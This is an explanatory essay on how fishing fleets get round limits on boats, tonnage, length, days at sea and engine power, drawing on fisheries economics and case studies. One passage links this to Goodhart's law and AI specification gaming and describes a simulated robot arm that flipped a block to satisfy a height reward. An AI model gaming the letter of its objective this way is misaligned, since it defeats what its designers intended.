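# How agents get round limits on measurable inputs: fishing rules, Goodhart's law and specification gaming in AI

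## What an input limit does and why agents work around it

In 1969 the Canadian government limited the number of boats that could fish commercially for salmon in British Columbia. A rule that limits what goes into an activity, such as boats, engine power, nets or days at sea, is called an input control. The government wanted fishermen to earn more and the salmon to be easier to manage. It used the number of boats as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the rule-maker cares about. Boat owners responded by building bigger boats. Officials then limited tonnage, and later length, types of gear and the combining of licences, but owners kept expanding whatever the rules didn't limit.

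Under the first rule, a boat with more than 10,000 pounds of salmon landings received an "A" licence, which its owner could transfer to a new boat of any size when the old one retired. Campbell (1972), a federal fisheries official who had worked on the programme, reports in *Limited Entry in the Salmon Fishery* that the department considered a tonnage rule at the outset but decided to watch a year of boatbuilding first. In that year owners replaced 76 boats totalling 187 tons with 76 boats totalling 596 tons, so the average rose from about 2.5 tons to nearly 8. Buyers paid $500 to $3,000 for small licensed boats, then retired them and transferred the licences to salmon seiners (boats that encircle a whole school with a large net) worth as much as $70,000.

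From June 1970 a new boat could have no more tonnage than the boat or boats it replaced. Hayward (1981) explains in *The B.C. Salmon Fishery* that a forty-foot boat needed a ten-ton licence and a fifty-foot boat needed fifteen tons or more, so an owner who wanted the longer boat bought the missing tons from somebody retiring a small one. Fishermen called this "pyramiding". It did not increase the fleet's licensed tonnage, but it moved tonnage from small gillnetters, which hang a net for fish to swim into, to seiners, which catch far more. Between 1968 and 1977 the number of seiners rose from 397 to 514, while gillnetters fell from 3,760 to 2,832. Swenerton (1993), in *A History of Pacific Fisheries Policy*, written for the fisheries department, records that officials also limited boat length but did not restrict gear types until 1977. Reimer, in *Multiple Margins of Fishing Behavior*, places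 the limit on combining licences last in the sequence of restrictions.

The fishermen's union had predicted some of this when it opposed the plan in 1968, arguing that saleable licences attached to boats rather than people would draw too much capital into the fishery.

The extent of the programme's failure is less clear than the sequence of rules suggests. According to Swenerton, the fleet's capacity was already excessive in 1969 and had doubled or trebled by 1982, while the value of its boats had risen by almost 500 per cent in real terms even though there were 1,500 fewer of them. The 500 per cent figure includes the market value of licences, which add nothing to the fleet's capacity to catch fish. Hayward cites an estimate that separates out the licences, in which the fleet's market value rose by 270 per cent up to 1977 but the real capital in it rose by only 49 per cent. Salmon prices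 were also booming, and the government gave Pacific fishermen $133 million in assistance between 1974 and 1981 while it was trying to shrink the fleet.

So a growing fleet is by itself poor evidence against the limit, because the fleet might have grown more without it. Swenerton thinks it highly likely that capacity would have done so. Rettig, in *Practices and Problems with Licence Limitation in the USA and Canada*, reports that the programme's defenders made the same argument, pointing to the growth of the Pacific halibut fishery, where Canada did not limit licences until 1979. According to Hayward, the economists Pearse and Wilen found that capital in the salmon fleet grew by 3.7 per cent a year after 1969, compared with 5.7 per cent before, but that redundant capital kept growing. The limit was meant to stop the build-up and did not, though it probably slowed it.

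### Why regulators limit boats

The economic case for limiting boats goes back to a 1954 article by H. Scott Gordon on fisheries that anybody may enter. A skipper deciding whether to join such a fishery compares the value of the catch with the cost of the trip, but ignores how much the trip reduces other boats' catches, because nobody charges for that. Holding back would not help the skipper, since competitors would catch the fish left in the water. Boats therefore keep arriving as long as a trip is profitable.

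A little notation shows where this ends. Let B be the weight of fish in the stock, p the price of fish, c the cost of one unit of fishing effort (say, one boat fishing for one day), and q the share of the stock which that unit takes. A day's fishing brings in p × q × B and costs c. While the first is larger, new boats enter, the stock shrinks, and the day's takings fall. Entry stops when

p × q × B = c,

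at which point the average boat earns no profit beyond what its crew and capital could have earned elsewhere. The fishery may still be feeding people and employing them, but the surplus it could have produced has gone on boats and fuel. The stock is also smaller than it need be, and a rise in the price of fish or a fall in the cost of fishing will push it lower still.

A regulator who holds the fleet below that point keeps p × q × B above c. The difference is the income the limit was meant to give fishermen, but it also makes a bigger engine worth buying. The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, says that if schemes to buy boats out of a fishery succeed, the higher profits give the remaining owners a reason to expand by whatever means the restrictions leave open.

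Managers worried about fish limit boats largely for practical reasons. An inspector can count and measure boats in harbour, but a catch happens at sea over a few hours, and the crew may throw part of it back before anyone on shore has seen it. Pope, in *Input and Output Controls*, a chapter of an FAO guidebook for fishery managers, adds that setting a catch limit requires a fairly precise estimate of a stock nobody can see. If a manager sets the allowed catch at half the stock but has overestimated the stock by 100 per cent, the fleet could legally take every fish. Limits on fishing effort can work with rougher estimates, because managers can judge over several years how a given amount of fishing affects the stock.

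Habit and politics also favour input limits. Rettig observes that commercial fishermen in North America already bought licences every year, so a cap on the number of licences looked like a small change. Canada licensed boats rather than fishermen partly because that was simpler to administer.

### The assumption inside the limit

Fisheries scientists express the link between fishing and its effect on a stock in one equation:

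F = q × E

F is fishing mortality, the rate at which fishing removes fish from the stock. E is nominal effort, meaning fishing activity as the rule counts it, for example in vessel days. The factor q, catchability, is the share of the stock that one unit of nominal effort takes. (Strictly, F is a continuous rate. An F of 0.2 a year, with no other deaths and no births, removes about 18 per cent of the fish and not 20, because the stock shrinks as the year goes on.)

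The regulator wants to control F but has authority over E. Limiting E controls F only if q stays constant. Suppose 100 boats fish 50 days each, which makes 5,000 vessel days, and each vessel day takes 0.004 per cent of the stock. F is then 0.2. If the owners fit better gear and q rises by half, F rises to 0.3, even though the same boats fish the same number of days and comply fully with the rule. To bring F back to 0.2, the regulator would have to cut fishing to about 3,300 vessel days. Scientists use "effective effort" to mean activity weighted by how well it catches fish, and "effort creep" to mean growth in effective effort per counted unit.

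Pope's condition is that a given amount of the regulated input should correspond to a constant ability to exploit fish. He thinks this holds tolerably well for boats that tow nets along the seabed, provided somebody corrects for improving technology. People commonly guess that the improvement is about 2 per cent a year, but Pope suspects the rate is higher where licences are scarce. Even at 2 per cent a year, a fleet's real capacity doubles in about 36 years with no change in the number of boats.

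Catchability can also change without anyone trying to change it. Some fish gather in dense schools, and when the stock declines there are fewer schools, each about as easy to catch as before. A day's fishing then takes a larger share of the remaining fish, so q rises just as the stock needs protection. Pope concludes that input limits do not suit such species at all. A rising q therefore doesn't prove that fishermen are working round the rule. Reimer also objects to the standard models because estimates of catchability mix biology and technology with the choices fishermen made under the old rules. A new rule changes those choices, so a value of q from before the limit may not describe the fleet that fishes under it.

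In British Columbia, E was the number of boats, so the 76 replacements of 1969 did not change it. They will have raised q, but q may not have tripled as tonnage did, since a boat with three times the hold does not necessarily catch three times the fish.

### Substitution, exploiting the definition, and hidden breach

People under a limit can get round it in three ways, and it matters which one a regulator is looking at.

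Input substitution means using more of an unlimited input to make up for a limited one. In the FAO's standard example, a rule fixes the length of boats, so owners build them wider or fit stronger engines. Economists call this capital stuffing when the substitute is investment in the boat itself. Input substitution is legal, needs no concealment, and may be ordinary good business. An owner with an ageing boat and a run of good seasons would probably have bought a better one anyway, and Rettig notes that defenders of the British Columbia programme counted the safety and comfort of the new boats as a benefit. The damage depends on how easily one input can replace another. Dupont (1989), in *Rent Dissipation in Restricted Access Fisheries*, estimated that salmon boats in the same fishery could substitute inputs only to a limited extent.

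An agent can instead exploit the way the rule defines or measures the limited quantity. Pope describes boats that fish with fixed nets under a limit on days at sea. When the boat returns to port, the count of days stops, but the nets stay in the water catching fish. The owner has obeyed the rule as written, but the recorded days no longer reflect the amount of fishing. In British Columbia, the 1968 rules allowed a licence for any boat already under construction, and Campbell recalls that a large number of fishermen turned out to have discussed a new boat with a shipyard just before the cut-off date. The department decided that construction began when the builder received a payment. Later, the government paid to remove salmon boats from the fishery, and some owners sold it boats that had salmon licences but did not fish for salmon. They then used a subsidy covering 35 per cent of the cost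 to build new boats for other species.

Hidden breach means exceeding the limit and concealing it. A mechanic can turn down an engine's output so that it passes certification, then turn it up again afterwards. Crews can land fish without reporting them, or report one species as another that still has quota left. Unlike the other responses, hidden breach is illegal and depends on the inspector not finding out.

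The boundaries depend on the wording of the law, so they differ between countries. Throwing dead fish overboard to save quota is often lawful, and some rules require it for fish over the limit. It is illegal in Norway, where boats must land everything they catch. The classification is still useful because the remedies differ. More inspectors will catch the engine that gained power after it was certified, but they won't stop the use of the wide boat that meets every requirement. Dealing with nets left out overnight requires a better definition of a fishing day.

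That example of discarding involves a catch quota, which is an output control because it limits what fishing produces rather than what goes into it. Quotas are still relevant here because they also limit a stand-in. The stock is affected by the number of fish that die, but the regulator can usually count only the weight of fish that reach the dock. Pope remarks that most "total allowable catches" are really total allowable landings. The recorded landings leave out discarded fish, most of which die, and any fish the crew landed in secret. If every landing and discard were recorded, a quota would remove one weakness of a boat limit, because a more powerful fleet would reach the quota sooner and then have to stop, whereas under a boat limit it would kill more fish.

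### Goodhart's law and specification gaming

The economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, described the general problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. Any observed statistical regularity, he wrote, "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." He was writing about the link between interest rates and the amount of money in the economy. In a fishery, the corresponding link is between the number of boats and the share of the stock they take, which looks steady when nobody is using it to limit fishing. The better-known version, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, is a later paraphrase and a stronger claim, since Goodhart wrote only of a tendency. His sentence gives no reason for the collapse, and theorists have since distinguished several mechanisms.

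In artificial intelligence research, specification gaming is behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome." Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) give this definition in *Specification gaming*, a post from the AI company DeepMind. In one of their cases, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead. Leaving nets fishing while the boat is in port is similar, but the robot's designers had misstated a goal, while the fishery's regulators had misstated a limit on people who had their own goals. A hidden breach, such as landing unreported fish, falls outside the definition because it breaks the rule as written.

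## Predicting what agents will substitute

Officials in British Columbia found out what salmon boat owners would substitute by watching them do it, and then restricted each substitute in turn. A regulator can predict much of the substitution before a rule takes effect by listing everything the agents could change in response, judging how well each item would replace the limited input, and asking whether the agents would gain from using it.

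A list of possible substitutes has to cover much more than the equipment an inspector can measure in harbour. Reimer, drawing on a 2012 paper by the economist M. D. Smith, names ten "margins" on which fishermen can act. Two are the amount and the type of gear. Most of the others are decisions about how to fish: the number of trips, their length, the grounds, the target species, the size of the fish and the product the crew make from them. An owner can also enter or leave the fishery, or work in a different one.

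Which of these matter depends on the limit. A cap on days at sea gives a skipper reason to fish longer hours and choose nearer grounds, because travelling uses up the limited days. A cap on boat length leaves days unlimited, so the obvious responses are to fish more days or fit a stronger engine. If the regulator leaves an item off the list, nobody will estimate how well it substitutes for the limited input.

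### How well one input replaces another

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which the ratio of the two inputs changes when their relative price changes by one per cent and output stays the same. A high σ means that replacement is easy.

Suppose a boat produces effective effort E from its size K and its gear G, with equal weights:

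E = (½K^ρ + ½G^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

At σ = 1, where ρ is zero, the formula becomes √(KG). The boat starts with size and gear both at 100, so effort is 100 for any σ. A new rule then cuts size to 50.

| σ | Effort if gear stays at 100 | Gear needed to bring effort back to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73 | 167 |
| 1 | 71 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 67 | no finite amount |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 50 | impossible |

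At σ = 0.5, doubling the gear to 200 raises effort only to 80, and increasing it to 1,000 raises effort to about 95. The first three rows barely differ before the owner has bought anything, so the drop in effort just after the limit is a poor guide to how long it will last.

A low elasticity doesn't make every limit effective, because the depth of the cut matters too. At σ = 0.5, a boat's effort can't exceed twice its size, however much gear it carries. If the rule had cut size to 60 instead of 50, the maximum would have been 120, and gear of 300 would have restored effort to 100.

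### Whether the replacement pays

An owner who could restore the old effort may not want to pay for it. Take the middle case, E = √(KG), let a unit of gear cost 1, and let each unit of effort bring in a return R. This is the p × q × B of the earlier equation for entry, so it rises with the price of fish and with the stock. The owner chooses gear to make

R√(KG) − G

as large as possible, and so keeps buying until the next unit of gear adds exactly its cost of 1. That happens at G = R²K/4, which makes effort RK/2. One more unit of size would then add R²/4 to profit. This is the shadow price of size, what the owner would gain from a little more of the limited input and so the most they would pay to get round the limit.

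| | Size | Return per unit of effort | Gear | Effort | Shadow price of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the limit | 100 | 3 | 225 | 150 | 2.25 |
| Just after it | 50 | 3 | 112.5 | 75 | 2.25 |
| After the stock doubles | 50 | 6 | 450 | 150 | 9 |

At first the limit works. Effort halves along with boat size, and the owner also gives up half the gear, since gear is less productive on a smaller boat. With less fishing, the stock recovers. If the stock doubles, so does the return, and four times as much gear is now worth buying. The recovery that the limit produced has therefore made it profitable to substitute gear for size, and effort returns to 150 with no change in the technology or the owner's character.

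Effort would not stay at 150, because that much fishing would run the stock down again. Suppose the return falls linearly from 6 at an effort of 75 to 3 at an effort of 150. Effort then settles at 112.5, where the return is 4.5. Half of the original reduction in effort remains, but the boat now carries about 253 units of gear, more than when it was twice the size.

A rise in the price of fish has the same effect even if the stock doesn't recover, and salmon prices rose steeply in the 1970s. So a regulator should test a proposed limit both at today's return and at the return the fishery would earn if the limit worked.

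A higher shadow price also gives owners more reason to respond in ways other than substitution. An owner who would gain 9 from another unit of size has four times as much reason as before to buy tonnage from somebody else, dispute how an inspector measures it, or lie about it. Where owners can trade tonnage, as they could in British Columbia, its price roughly indicates how much they would gain from getting round the limit.

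### Estimates from working fleets

Economists disagreed about how easily fishing boats can substitute one input for another. In 1979 Crutchfield argued that boats in effect use their inputs in fixed proportions, as in the bottom row of the first table. If so, a regulator could limit whichever input was easiest to count and ignore the rest. Scott argued the same year that fishing technology leaves wide scope for substitution, which would make a limit on any single input unreliable.

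Squires (1987), in *Fishing Effort*, reached a conclusion closer to Scott's. He used 1980 and 1981 records for 42 New England otter trawlers, boats that drag a net, when regulation hardly restricted their catch. He estimated the elasticity of substitution at 2.125 between capital and energy, 1.946 between labour and energy, and 0.726 between capital and labour. An owner short of capital could therefore substitute fuel much more easily than crew.

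However, Squires's category of capital combined the hull, engine and gear, so we can't tell from his figures whether nets will replace tonnage. He also gave no standard errors, and the boats he studied averaged 120 tons, against 70 for the fleet. Squires thought the potential for unrestricted inputs to expand was serious, but he didn't conclude that partial limits were useless. He cited theoretical work by Anderson showing that limiting only some inputs can raise a fishery's income in certain cases, and suggested that managers might limit the input that is easiest to monitor.

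Dupont (1990), in *Input Controls in a Fishery*, objected to using elasticities of this kind for a fleet already under a limit. They assume that owners choose every input freely and respond to prices, whereas an owner under a tonnage rule faces a ceiling. She used the elasticity of intensity instead, a measure that the economist Erwin Diewert had defined in 1974:

elasticity of intensity = percentage change in the unlimited input ÷ percentage change in the limited input

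A negative value means the inputs are substitutes, so owners use more of one when they cut the other. A positive value means they are complements, so owners who cut one also cut the other.

Dupont showed that the conventional cross-price elasticity equals the elasticity of intensity multiplied by the limited input's response to its own price. In Squires's fishery a one per cent rise in the price of capital reduced its use by about 2.8 per cent. An elasticity of intensity of −0.4 would appear there as a cross-price elasticity of about 1.1, and a regulator who read that as the response to a limit would expect far too much substitution. (Dupont accepts the conventional measure for Squires's own trawlers, since regulation didn't restrict their inputs.)

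Her data came from a random survey of Pacific fishermen for 1982, eleven years after officials had effectively capped each salmon boat's tonnage. She kept only boats dedicated to salmon: 21 seiners, 84 trollers (which tow lines of hooks), 80 gillnetters and 60 gillnet-trollers. For each type, she estimated the highest profit a boat could earn by choosing its labour, fuel and gear, given prices and three things the owner could not choose: tonnage, the number of fishing days allowed and the stock of fish. From this she worked out how much of each input an owner would use at a given tonnage.

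| Response to a one per cent change in tonnage | Labour | Fuel | Gear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seiners | −0.010 (0.029) | +0.336 (0.180) | −0.425 (0.251) |
| Gillnet-trollers | +0.452 (0.170) | +0.571 (0.356) | +1.608 (1.253) |

The figures in brackets are standard errors. On these estimates, a seiner owner who loses 10 per cent of tonnage uses about 4 per cent more gear and 3 per cent less fuel. A gillnet-troller owner in the same position uses less of all three inputs. Dupont reports that trollers behaved much like seiners, and gillnetters like gillnet-trollers, though she doesn't publish their figures.

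She concluded that the tonnage limit had moderate success with gillnetters and gillnet-trollers but failed with the other two types of boat. Seiners made up 8 per cent of the fleet but landed 38 per cent of the fish. Gillnetters and gillnet-trollers together landed another 38 per cent, so most of the catch came from the types for which she judged the limit a failure.

The evidence for seiners is weak. Dupont marks the gear estimate as significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the range within two standard errors of it runs from about −0.93 to +0.08. She also counts labour as a substitute, but that estimate is only a third of its standard error. Her model has 28 coefficients and the seiner sample has 21 boats, although each boat supplies data for four equations.

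Another problem was that in three of the four samples, including the seiners, the first estimates implied that boats would supply less fish when the price rose. Profit-maximising owners wouldn't do that, so she re-estimated the model to rule this out, and reports that the elasticities of intensity didn't change.

The finding that gear is a complement on gillnet-trollers is no more secure, because the estimate of +1.608 is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Gear could be a substitute on those boats as well. All the figures come from comparing boats of different tonnage in a single year, and owners who chose a small boat may differ from those whom a rule forced into one.

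Another difficulty is that fishing crews are usually paid a share of the catch, whereas Dupont and Squires both valued labour at what the crew could have earned ashore. Squires and Walden, in *The Economics of Production in Marine Fisheries*, report McConnell and Price's warning that paying crews this way may bias this type of estimate.

These doubts weaken Dupont's practical advice less than they weaken her individual numbers. She recommended limiting inputs that have few substitutes, or whose elasticity of intensity with the unlimited inputs is zero or positive. A regulator limiting several inputs can compare the pairs to find the best combination. Her results also made her doubt input limits altogether, and she urged regulators to plan a switch to tradable catch quotas or taxes.

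But a limit can fail even when the elasticity of intensity is positive. In the worked example, halving the boat's size at an unchanged return also halved its gear, so the elasticity of intensity was +1 and gear counted as a complement. Effort still went back to 150 after the stock doubled. Dupont's estimates hold the stock and prices constant, so they cover the response to the limit but not the response to a later rise in the return. The tonnage limit may have looked successful on gillnet-trollers in 1982 partly because the return to fishing had not yet made extra gear worthwhile.

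Substitution is also only one way for a fishery to lose income. In her 1989 paper, Dupont considered it alongside two others, too many boats and the wrong mix of boat types, and questioned why policy had concentrated on substitution.

Estimates from one fleet may not transfer to another, even in the same country. For *An Empirical Investigation of the Input Substitutability*, Daouli, Demoussis and Fousekis interviewed the owners of 74 inshore and 35 open-sea boats in Greece about their fishing in 1995 and 1996. In the inshore fleet, nearly every pair of inputs had an elasticity of substitution above 1. In the open-sea fleet, capital (here horsepower and tonnage), gear and consumables such as fuel replaced one another only weakly. Gear was a poor replacement for capital in both fleets.

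Daouli and colleagues measured labour in days of fishing and found that it was easy to replace in both fleets, so they expected limits on fishing time to lead to bigger boats and more gear. Greece had restricted trawlers' fishing time since the early 1960s. Between 1964 and 1995, the number of boats in the open-sea fleet grew by 1.1 per cent a year and its total horsepower by 4.5 per cent. That fits the prediction, although engines might have grown without the restriction. Daouli and colleagues concluded that a policy has to cover a fairly large set of inputs to protect the stock.

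### Why an estimate may not survive the new rule

All these estimates describe how people responded to the rules and prices of their time, so Reimer's objection to old catchability figures applies to them too. That objection is a case of the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 warning against predicting a policy's effect entirely from a relationship that changes with the policy. An elasticity can be safely applied under new rules only if it reflects what boats and nets can physically do.

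A fleet of 23 trawlers in the Bering Sea shows how large the error can be. The boats fish for bottom-dwelling species such as rock sole, yellowfin sole and cod, but their nets also bring up halibut. Before 2008, managers set a total allowable catch of each target species for the whole fleet, and a cap on its halibut catch. These were limits on outputs rather than inputs, but they pose the same forecasting problem. Managers kept closing the fishery because the fleet had reached its halibut cap, so the trawlers seemed unable to avoid halibut.

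In 2008, Amendment 80 to the fishery's management plan gave each boat a share of the target catch based on its past landings. Owners could either fish from a common pool or put their shares into a cooperative, which received its own halibut allowance. Sixteen boats belonging to seven companies formed the first cooperative.

Reimer uses a simple model to explain why this mattered. At each step a skipper picks the fishing ground j with the highest value of

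expected target catch − ρ × expected halibut − r × distance to j

ρ is what catching halibut costs the skipper, and r is what travelling costs. Under the shared cap, ρ was low because a skipper who avoided halibut mostly left more of the cap for rivals, and r was high because rivals kept catching sole while the skipper travelled. Individual shares raise ρ and lower r. In Reimer's simulations, what the boats appear able to catch changes with each combination of ρ and r, even though the fish and the nets stay the same.

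Reimer, Abbott and Wilen (2017) argue in *Fisheries Production* that boats working under one set of rules explore only part of what is possible, so their data are a poor guide to the rest, even over a short period.

The Bering Sea trawlers changed how they fished quickly once the amendment gave them a reason to, using options they already had. Abbott, Haynie and Reimer, in a summary for the US fisheries agency NOAA Fisheries, report that the fleet's catch shifted dramatically away from halibut and similar species and towards valuable ones. Skippers left halibut-rich grounds and moved on after a haul with a lot of halibut. They also fished less at night, when halibut are more abundant. The share of fishing done in darkness fell by about five percentage points in 2008, and by eight between January and April.

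In *Empirical Models of Fisheries Production* (2017), Reimer, Abbott and Haynie then estimated a conventional production model for a fishery going through this kind of change, to test what a forecaster would have concluded beforehand. Using only data from before the change led to misleading conclusions about what boats could do afterwards, although the technology was effectively the same.

Abbott, Wilen and Reimer found in *Technology or Incentives?* that the boats caught considerably more rock sole for a given amount of halibut after the 2008 amendment. They acknowledge that shifts in the stock, such as changes in where the fish were, may also have contributed, and annual surveys were too infrequent to separate the two effects. Skippers also began leaving a spot after a bad haul, which is stronger evidence that incentives had changed because fish moving around would not easily explain it.

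Evidence from New England shows a limit to this lesson. Scheld and Walden, in *An Analysis of Fishing Selectivity for Northeast US Multispecies Bottom Trawlers*, examined 40,692 observed tows by 408 boats between 2007 and 2014. In 2010 managers gave most of the fleet tradable group quotas. Haddock were plentiful and cod were scarce, so boats now had reason to catch haddock without cod, though the two species often swim together. Selectivity improved significantly on Georges Bank, one of the two grounds in the study, but it remained imperfect because some of the earlier difficulty in separating the species had been physical.

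The Bering Sea result suggests that estimates of substitution made before an input is limited will more often be too low than too high. Agents have little reason to look for replacements for an input while it is unlimited, so their best substitutes may not yet appear in any data. Dupont partly avoided this problem because the salmon boats she studied had been under a tonnage limit for eleven years. But her figures cover only that limit and three inputs, and leave out most of the ten margins on Reimer's list. A regulator considering a cap on boat length would probably learn more from a similar fleet that already has one than from a careful estimate based on an uncapped fleet.

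## Recognising circumvention: boat length, days at sea, engine power and mesh size

The evidence of circumvention depends on the method. An unusually wide boat is easy to see from the quay, but an engine more powerful than its certificate states looks like any other, and a crew can destroy an illegal net before an inspector boards. Owners also change their boats and habits for reasons unrelated to the rules, so a regulator who sees a possible sign of circumvention has to consider what else could have caused it.

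### Boat length

In 1970 the Alaska legislature banned seiners longer than 58 feet from fishing for salmon, according to *58 Foot Salmon Seine Limit*, state representative Carl Moses's sponsor statement for a later bill. Owners kept to the length limit but made their boats bigger in other ways. MarineLink (2011) reports that a steel boat of this class was typically 22 feet wide twenty years earlier, while a new one on sea trials in Oregon was 26 feet wide. If depth grew in the same proportion, the new boat would have about 40 per cent more room inside. CFEC, the state commission that controls entry to Alaska's fisheries, says the trade press calls such boats "Super 8s" and that they look enormous beside a traditional 58-footer.

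This is input substitution, and the best evidence that the rule caused it is the boats' awkward shape. Kapp, in a submission to Alaska's Board of Fisheries, quotes people in the trade on the difficulty of fitting a 26-foot beam into 58 feet. The bow has to stand almost vertical, and the hull tracks less easily through the water than a longer one would. An owner free to choose the length would be unlikely to order that shape. Kapp adds that the few 58-foot boats still being built can hold more than many longer boats, which a general fashion for wide hulls wouldn't explain. Other causes may have contributed, since owners now also use these boats for halibut and crab, and a wider boat may be safer.

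Owners also alter boats they already have. The Baird Maritime column *Modified and made-to-fit* describes older steel boats with sponsons, sections added to the sides to enlarge the hold without changing the licensed length. This is also substitution, but other alterations exploit the definition of length. If a boat is too long for a licence, the owner may cut off part of a sloping bow, or cut holes in the hull ahead of the first watertight bulkhead so that the space no longer counts towards the length. One Alaskan boat had a rudder post that leaned forward, which reduced its measured length by nearly a foot because inspectors at the time measured to the top of the post.

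The column also describes an owner who cut four feet out of the middle of a tape measure before the inspector arrived. This was an attempt at hidden breach, and the inspector noticed. The columnist admits he hasn't always checked such stories, so they suggest what owners might try but not how often they do it.

In 2001 the National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS), the US federal fisheries agency, rewrote its definition of vessel length after disputes over whether bulwarks, the raised sides around the deck, were part of the bow and stern. Owners then removed bulwarks, fitted detachable bowsprits and modified decking. A proposal submitted to Alaska's Board of Fisheries by Kluberton, a board member, would have defined an anchor roller as a device that adds no flotation, deck space or structural support, which suggests that some anchor rollers had been doing so. Some boats apparently break the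 limit outright. A memorandum submitted to the board by BBEDC, a development corporation in Bristol Bay, says that some salmon boats there exceed the 32-foot limit and that state troopers could measure them in the shipyard.

In the federal fisheries of the Gulf of Alaska, owners had another reason to keep their boats short. Boats under 60 feet did not have to carry government observers, while boats of 60 to 124 feet had to carry them for 30 per cent of their fishing and longer boats for all of it. By 2009 the North Pacific Fishery Management Council, which recommends rules for these waters, was worried about wide 58-footers entering the cod fishery. It considered limiting each licence to one foot of width for every three feet of boat length, or capping tonnage.

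NMFS's *Vessel Capacity Limits in the Gulf of Alaska (GOA) Fixed Gear Recency* (2009), written for the council with federal enforcement officers, advised it to drop the proposed width limit. The council wanted to stop unused licences and unusually efficient boats from adding to the competition for cod, but NMFS doubted that the limit would do so. The limit would be attached to the licence, not the boat, so an owner could build a boat 58 feet long and 22 feet wide, then buy or lease a licence from a 70-foot boat, which would allow a width of 23.3 feet. The wide boat would still fish in the under-60-foot class, and its owner would only have paid more for the licence. Salmon boat owners in British Columbia had bought up tonnage in much the same way. NMFS added that owners could instead improve their gear, engines or navigation equipment, or build to just under the permitted ratio of width to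 length.

The agency also asked why the council had chosen a width-to-length ratio of one to three. At that ratio a 58-foot boat could be only 19.3 feet wide, narrower than the typical steel seiner of about 1991, although the proposal exempted boats that were already wider than the limit.

Officers can check a boat's length at the dock, but measuring its width and depth reliably requires a dry dock. NMFS counted about eight to ten qualified surveyors in Alaska and the Puget Sound area, for a rule that might have covered thousands of boats, and estimated that surveying a 58-foot boat in a remote port could cost $1,200 plus $1,500 in travel. It suggested that the council look at limits on the catch per trip, gear restrictions or quotas. So a regulator who limits a second dimension to stop owners from building wider boats may have to rely on a measurement that officers can't check at the dock.

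### Days at sea

The European Union tried to rebuild four depleted cod stocks by limiting landings and cutting the time boats could spend at sea. Its first plan, adopted in 2004, set different allowances of days for 39 categories of gear. In some cases boats with smaller mesh received more days, so an owner could gain fishing time by switching to a net that caught more young fish. The second plan, in force from 2009, instead limited kilowatt-days (engine power multiplied by days at sea).

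The National Federation of Fishermen's Organisations (NFFO), a UK industry body, argued that these limits were producing the opposite of what the EU wanted. FiskerForum reported the complaint during the federation's talks with the British government over the 2011/12 rules. According to the federation, some boats left the cod zone for part of the year or paid for extra days, but when those options ran out, many fished as best they could in the time they had and threw large amounts of cod and other fish overboard. NFFO (2012) later called effort control "a colossal distraction" and said it was difficult to show that limits on time at sea had directly saved a single cod. The federation represents owners whose fishing days the plan was cutting, so its account needs checking against other sources.

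In 2011 the EU's scientific committee for fisheries and the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea evaluated the EU's cod recovery plan. *Lessons for fisheries management from the EU cod recovery plan* (Kraak, Bailey and colleagues, 2013), by scientists who had worked on the evaluation, explains why the plan failed. The plan required fishing mortality to fall by between 10 and 25 per cent a year in most cases, but it fell by an average of 1.5 per cent a year in the North Sea and not at all in the Irish Sea and west of Scotland. It probably fell somewhat in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden, but the data there were too poor to measure by how much.

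Kraak and colleagues agree with the federation that cutting effort doesn't cut fishing mortality in proportion. A skipper who loses a quarter of his days will give up the worst quarter. To estimate the effect, they removed from Irish trawlers' 2010 logbooks the 25 per cent of trips that earned least per unit of effort. In the fisheries that targeted cod, the cod catch fell by only 5 per cent in the Irish Sea and 7 per cent west of Scotland. In an Irish Sea fishery where cod was an accidental catch, it fell by 23 per cent, because the lowest-earning trips were not especially poor in cod. The exercise shows only what skippers could do, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. Between 2006 and 2009, revenue per unit of effort rose in the North Sea fleets they examined, and the fleet consolidated into larger and more powerful boats. Satellite tracking of Irish boats from 2006 to 2010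 showed a steady rise in fishing where cod were moderately or highly abundant.

Skippers who choose better trips use knowledge in place of time, which is a form of input substitution. The records then show higher catch or revenue per counted day. Higher fish prices would also raise revenue, so the tracking data are more informative than the earnings.

The evaluation gives the federation less support on discarding. Kraak and colleagues mainly blame the landings quotas. Cod swim with haddock and other species, so a boat that had used up its cod quota could keep fishing for haddock and legally throw the extra cod away. The known cod catch west of Scotland in 2009 and 2010 was six to seven times the quota. The EU had added effort limits partly to reduce this problem. Most of the 14 North Sea vessel owners and operators surveyed for the evaluation said the plan had made them discard fish, but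 Kraak and colleagues could not identify how it would have increased discards of species other than cod.

The limits also failed for reasons other than circumvention. Governments could calculate each fleet's allowance from its effort in 2004–2006 or 2005–2007, and in most cases effort had already fallen below that level by 2008. If a fleet used 100 units of effort in the reference years and 80 in 2008, a 25 per cent cut from 100 would leave it with 75, only 6 per cent less than it was already using. Some fleets had no need to circumvent the limits because their allowance exceeded the effort they wanted to use. Seals west of Scotland may also have been eating more cod than scientists had assumed, so a stock's failure to recover isn't by itself a sign that anybody is evading the rules.

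The plan also exempted groups of vessels from the effort limits if cod made up no more than 1.5 per cent of their catch, which boats could exploit by catching more of other fish. A group that catches 2 tonnes of cod in a total of 100 tonnes does not qualify, but if it catches another 40 tonnes of other fish, perhaps with a smaller mesh, it qualifies while killing just as much cod. Kraak and colleagues identify this as a design flaw but doubt that it did much damage, because few groups received the exemption and they took 5 per cent or less of the cod caught by the regulated gears.

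### Engine power

Kilowatt-days depend on the power written on a boat's certificate. If an engine certified at 500 kilowatts delivers 1,000, the boat uses up its allowance half as fast as it should. It can also tow a bigger net and reach the grounds sooner. This is a hidden breach, and the only direct way to detect it is to measure the engine's power.

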